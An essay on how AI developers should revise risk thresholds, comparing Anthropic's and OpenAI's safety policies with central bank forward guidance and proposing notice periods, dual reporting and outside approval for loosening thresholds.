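Intelligence agencies withhold evidence to protect their sources. AI developers also have reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of a biological test could help an attacker and a training plan could help a competitor. Both can still explain why they changed a judgment. Many of the lines about sources are still missing from the declassified missile estimate of September 1961, but readers can see which numbers changed, which assumption failed and who disagreed.

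A clear public version is harder to produce at the last minute. The agency heads approved the Iran estimate on the understanding that it would stay secret, but days later the president decided to release its main judgments. The national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, felt he could not rewrite them for the public because Congress would compare the two versions and suspect manipulation. Treverton concludes that analysts should write such judgments from the start as though they will become public.

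Developers should do the same, and make the public version by cutting the private one instead of writing a separate, more reassuring account. An outside reviewer with access to both can then confirm that the cuts don't change the conclusion, as METR has done with Anthropic's reports. The company should say whether each cut protects security or commercial secrets. Commercial secrets usually lose their value within a few years, so the company could set a date for publishing them, much as the Federal Reserve releases its staff forecasts after five years. Outsiders could then check whether the company's original explanation was the real one.

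## Changing a risk threshold after the forecast moves

When a company's forecast shows its models crossing a risk threshold a year sooner than expected, the company can speed up its safeguards, delay its models or raise the threshold. Raising the threshold is by far the cheapest option. It is sometimes also the right one, because people chose the old threshold when they knew less. Two central banks faced a similar choice in 2014, when unemployment was falling toward the levels named in their promises much faster than they had forecast.

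### Interest rates and unemployment

In August 2013 the Bank of England promised not to raise its interest rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment fell from 7.8% to 7%, a kind of promise economists call *forward guidance*. The Bank wanted people to borrow and invest without fearing that rates would rise at the first good economic news. It expected unemployment to take about three years to reach 7%.

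Firms then hired far more people than the Bank had expected. By February 2014 the latest unemployment figure was 7.1%, and the Bank replaced the threshold with looser guidance that it would look at a wide range of indicators and that any rate rises would be gradual. In the three months to February, unemployment was 6.9%.

The Bank kept rates low after unemployment reached 7%. It had explained from the start that reaching 7% would only make it reconsider, and it had listed conditions, such as a forecast of high inflation, that would cancel the promise. It decided that the economy still had unused capacity, and it did not raise the rate above 0.5% until August 2018. The Bank still lost some credibility over the change. In June 2014, after the governor, Mark Carney, hinted that rates might rise sooner than markets expected, a member of Parliament compared the Bank to an "unreliable boyfriend",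 and the nickname stuck.

The US Federal Reserve had started with dates and moved to a threshold:

| Announced | How long rates would stay near zero |
|---|---|
| August 2011 | At least through mid-2013 |
| January 2012 | At least through late 2014 |
| September 2012 | At least through mid-2015 |
| December 2012 | At least while unemployment was above 6.5%, if forecast inflation stayed at or below 2.5% |
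| March 2014 | For a considerable time after the Fed stopped buying bonds, with no unemployment figure |

Each later date could mean either that the Fed would do more to help the economy or that it had become more pessimistic about it. A threshold avoids this ambiguity because people can work out for themselves that rates may rise sooner if the economy improves.

In December 2012 the Fed thought that its 6.5% unemployment threshold was consistent with its earlier guidance that rates would stay low at least through mid-2015, but unemployment was down to 6.3% by April 2014. The Fed had already announced in December 2013 that it would probably keep rates low well after unemployment fell below 6.5%. In March 2014 it dropped the threshold and said that its intentions had not changed. One policymaker, Narayana Kocherlakota, voted against the new wording because he thought it weakened the credibility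 of the Fed's promise to bring inflation back up to 2%. The Fed first raised rates in December 2015, when unemployment was 5%.

Both banks used the unemployment rate as a proxy for the economy's unused capacity, which is harder to measure. When the rate became a bad guide, they could drop it and keep the policy. Test scores are a similar proxy for danger. An AI developer should therefore publish the purpose of each threshold alongside it, so that outsiders can judge whether a replacement serves the same purpose.

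### The case for and against tying one's hands

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why people may ignore a promise that its maker can change later. Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defenses there. Builders put up houses anyway because they know the government will want to protect the families who move in, and the government then pays for the defenses. The government would have done better if it had been unable to reverse its decision.

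An AI developer that promises to hold back a dangerous model has the same problem. When a model crosses the threshold, the company will already have paid for training, and customers will be waiting. Rivals who expect the company to give in have no reason to slow down, and its own engineers have less reason to hurry with the safeguards. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules that are slow to change except in emergencies, and suggested that new economic rules might take effect only after two years.

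One argument for allowing changes is that people who make an unchangeable promise without knowing what it will require may end up abandoning it altogether. In 1990 Britain promised to keep the pound within a fixed range against other European currencies. On September 16, 1992, the government raised interest rates from 10% to 12%, announced a further rise to 15%, and then left the arrangement that evening.

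A made-up example shows how the two arguments fit together. A company promises to hold back any model that crosses its threshold before the safeguards are ready. There is an 80% chance that the threshold is about right, in which case keeping the promise will cost $100 million. There is a 20% chance that it is badly wrong, in which case keeping the promise will block harmless models and cost $1 billion. Breaking the promise openly would cost $300 million in lost trust.

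If the company can't revise the threshold, it keeps the promise when the threshold is right and breaks it when the threshold is wrong. Now allow revisions:

- If revising costs $20 million, the company will revise even a good threshold, since that is cheaper than the $100 million it costs to comply.
- If revising costs $200 million, the company will keep a good threshold and revise a bad one, since that is cheaper than breaking the promise.

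Revising a threshold should therefore burden a developer more than keeping a good promise but less than breaking a bad one. Susanne Lohmann reached a similar conclusion about central banks in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), where politicians can overrule the bank, but only at some loss to themselves. Nobody knows how large these burdens are for an AI developer. The burden of revising comes mostly from delay, public explanation and outside scrutiny, and a company can choose in advance how much of each to accept.

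### Why Anthropic dropped its promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment with a list of what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards, such as protecting model weights from powerful states' hackers, are now only on the second list.

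Anthropic's reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

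The old promise also had an exception for rivals. As GovAI explains, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. This was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was unconditional.

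Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it mainly by pointing to the old promise's effects inside the company. The promise worked well when the goal was hard but achievable. Many teams had to cooperate to stop people from tricking Anthropic's models into helping with biological weapons, and Karnofsky doubts they would have done so without the policy. The next set of safeguards had to protect the models from state-backed hackers, and he saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing development, possibly for years.

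Honest measurement became harder because staff knew that declaring a threshold crossed could do the company great damage, which put them under pressure to find that no model had crossed it. Karnofsky does not think they made unreasonable judgments, but he felt the pressure himself. He also doubts that a pause would have alarmed the world into acting. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer show that the biological risk was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company could spend a long time unable to reassure people or to convince them of the danger.

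Critics reply that the promise was useful because breaking it would have been embarrassing. GovAI expects that a broken promise would provoke a much stronger reaction than a report that admits to a high risk but still justifies releasing the model. It also worries that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without copying Anthropic's new reports. It adds that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation than it has.

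GovAI nevertheless came to see the rewrite more favorably after studying it closely, because it prefers an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. It also points out that the company kept all its existing safeguards.

In November 2026, less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. That decision supports both sides' arguments. The old policy would by then have required security that Karnofsky considered unattainable, so the company would probably have had to pause, use its exception or break its promise. But Anthropic had removed that promise shortly before it would have mattered most. According to Zinner, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold when it disclosed the decision to investors.

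On balance, Anthropic's old promise looks unworkable, but that justified replacing only the part that was impossible to keep. GovAI suggests firm commitments that Anthropic could have made without giving up much, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals or a requirement for board approval before releasing models above a certain level of capability.

### How the wording of the thresholds changed

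Anthropic also changed its thresholds. On February 10, 2026, it judged that its newest model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which was then its lower threshold for automated research. It warned that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the rewrite removed the lower threshold, so a model that had been close to a threshold was now much further from the nearest one. Karnofsky had been pressing for a new policy for about a year, so the timing doesn't show that the February 10 judgment caused the change.

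Three of the four updates that followed changed a threshold again:

| Version | Threshold | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (April) | Automated AI research | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year | Progress means what AI can do, and researchers' productivity doesn't count |
| 3.3 (May) | Novel biological and chemical weapons | A model significantly helps attackers cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | A model replaces scarce world-leading experts, and the damage could be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse |
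| 3.4 (July) | Automated AI research | Silent on whether steady progress could count | Steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI |

Anthropic said on its website that the April change did not significantly alter the policy's substance. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the definition, made to better reflect its intentions. Both descriptions may be sincere, but they show why a rule about changing thresholds must also cover clarifications.

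The baseline also changed, from the years 2018–2024 in the February wording to the fastest extended rate of progress without significant help from AI in the July wording. A year of progress that crossed the threshold under the February baseline could therefore fall short of it under the July baseline.

Anthropic gave a good reason for the July change. The threshold is meant to mark the point at which AI speeds up its own development more and more. The company argues that progress may well stay steady if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere. But AI could then be doing most of the research without the company crossing the threshold. Anthropic admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize."

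The May change is harder to classify. It made the threshold stricter by lowering the amount of damage that counts, but it also requires a model to do more, since helping experts is no longer enough. Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold if a well-funded team with recent PhDs could use it to do everything, from design to release, that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. In its changelog, Anthropic explains only that the new wording tracks the threat better. thezvi considers this team a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to a new weapon.

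### When a rival goes first

Under a provision in the body of its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and conclude that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

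Anthropic's current policy works in the opposite direction. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly in the lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its main competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe. Otherwise, it may proceed.

The difference matters most when nobody knows how safe a rival's model is, which will happen often. OpenAI's clause keeps the stricter requirement in place until the company can justify loosening it, while Anthropic's leaves the company free to go ahead when evidence is lacking. Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether its conditions apply.

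OpenAI's clause is therefore the better design, but companies could still use it to loosen their safeguards one after another. Suppose three companies have the same clause and all score 90 on a scale of safeguards. A fourth releases a dangerous model with a score of 40. The first company drops to 60, the second cites that drop and goes to 55, and the third goes to 50. All three are still more protective than the fourth, but they have lost most of their lead over it. Each company also decides for itself whether the clause's conditions are met. An outside evaluator could confirm that the rival's model is dangerous and poorly protected, and judge how much loosening that justifies.

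### Rules for changing a threshold

The simplest rule is to report results under both the old and the new threshold for a while. If the invented company raised its threshold from 80 to 92 in July, it would report both crossing dates, January under the old threshold and April under the new one.

Anthropic already does something similar for its safety goals by keeping an archive of former ones. For most of its policy updates, it also publishes a marked-up copy showing the changed words. Readers can't tell from either whether a model that counts as below the new threshold would have crossed the old one.

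Outsiders can sometimes work this out if they have the old wording and enough data. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reached a similar conclusion from METR's published findings four days before Anthropic told investors that it had met the July definition. But the old wording has to be clear enough to apply. The February definition had two possible readings, so Anthropic would have needed to choose one or report a result for each.

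A notice period would stop a company from changing a threshold just as a model reaches it. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. Its latest definition for automated research took effect on July 8, 2026, and its August report assessed its models as of a week later. METR later found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The July change may not have affected Anthropic's verdict, but readers can't be sure without a verdict under the April wording.

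With 90 days' notice, the July definition would have taken effect on October 6, and the new definition for novel weapons on August 24. The August report would have had to use the earlier wording for both. The two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott suggested for economic rules would be far too long for AI. Ninety days is enough for at least one quarterly forecast to appear before the new threshold applies.

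The same rule would have exposed a change to Anthropic's safeguards. On May 14, 2025, the company narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights. It activated the narrowed standard eight days later. Anthropic argued that the dangers didn't call for protection against such insiders, which may be right. Under a notice period, it would have had to meet the old standard for almost three months or admit that it couldn't.

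A notice period would have done the Bank of England little harm. If it had announced in February 2014 that it would drop its 7% threshold in May, unemployment would have fallen below 7% in the meantime. The Bank would then have had to reconsider its interest rate, but could have left it unchanged. An AI developer can also set some of its thresholds to trigger a review instead of a pause. In 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help into a checkpoint that leads to more tests and faster preparation. It did so because it no longer thought that this ability alone required stronger safeguards.

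Companies should also publish forecasts and change thresholds on separate dates. The Bank of England announced its new guidance on the same day as the forecast that made the old guidance obsolete. An AI developer that does both at once may be tempted to base the size of the threshold change on how badly it needs more time. If it publishes forecasts in January, April, July and October, it could review its thresholds each March, using evidence about harm. The reviewers would still know the latest forecast, so separate dates reduce this temptation without removing it. They work best if different people make the forecasts and review the thresholds.

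Tightening a threshold should be easier than loosening one because, as with forecasts, understating risk does more harm than overstating it. A company could tighten a threshold immediately but give 90 days' notice before loosening one. For a change that is stricter in some ways and looser in others, such as the one in May, it could apply both the old and new definitions during the notice period and treat a model as over the threshold if it meets either. Nobody would then have to decide whether the change was stricter overall.

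Companies still need to be able to loosen a threshold. As thezvi points out, a company that can never make its rules more lenient can't risk making them strict. But thezvi thinks the rules are now much too easy to change, especially when a release is coming, and that companies should make some real sacrifices to keep to a threshold even after they come to think it is mistaken.

The last rule would require outside approval before a company loosens a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's reports and approve the reviewers, but it still cannot veto changes to the policy. Giving it that power would be an easy first step. An evaluator with access to private evidence, as METR has had,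 could separately check whether the facts support the change.

Karnofsky has warned that few organizations have both the expertise and the independence to review Anthropic's risks, and that the company would have little recourse against an unreasonable reviewer. This is a reason to limit the reviewer's job to deciding whether the evidence supports the new threshold, and to leave questions about strategy to the company. The review could run during the 90 days, so it need not add delay. In an emergency, the company could loosen a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the reviewer approved it.

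Requiring outside approval might not have saved Anthropic's old promise. GovAI first reacted negatively to the rewrite but ended up accepting most of the company's reasoning, and a reviewer with a veto could have changed its mind in the same way. But Anthropic would have had to make its case before dropping the promise, and the reviewer could have insisted on some of the firmer commitments GovAI suggested in exchange.
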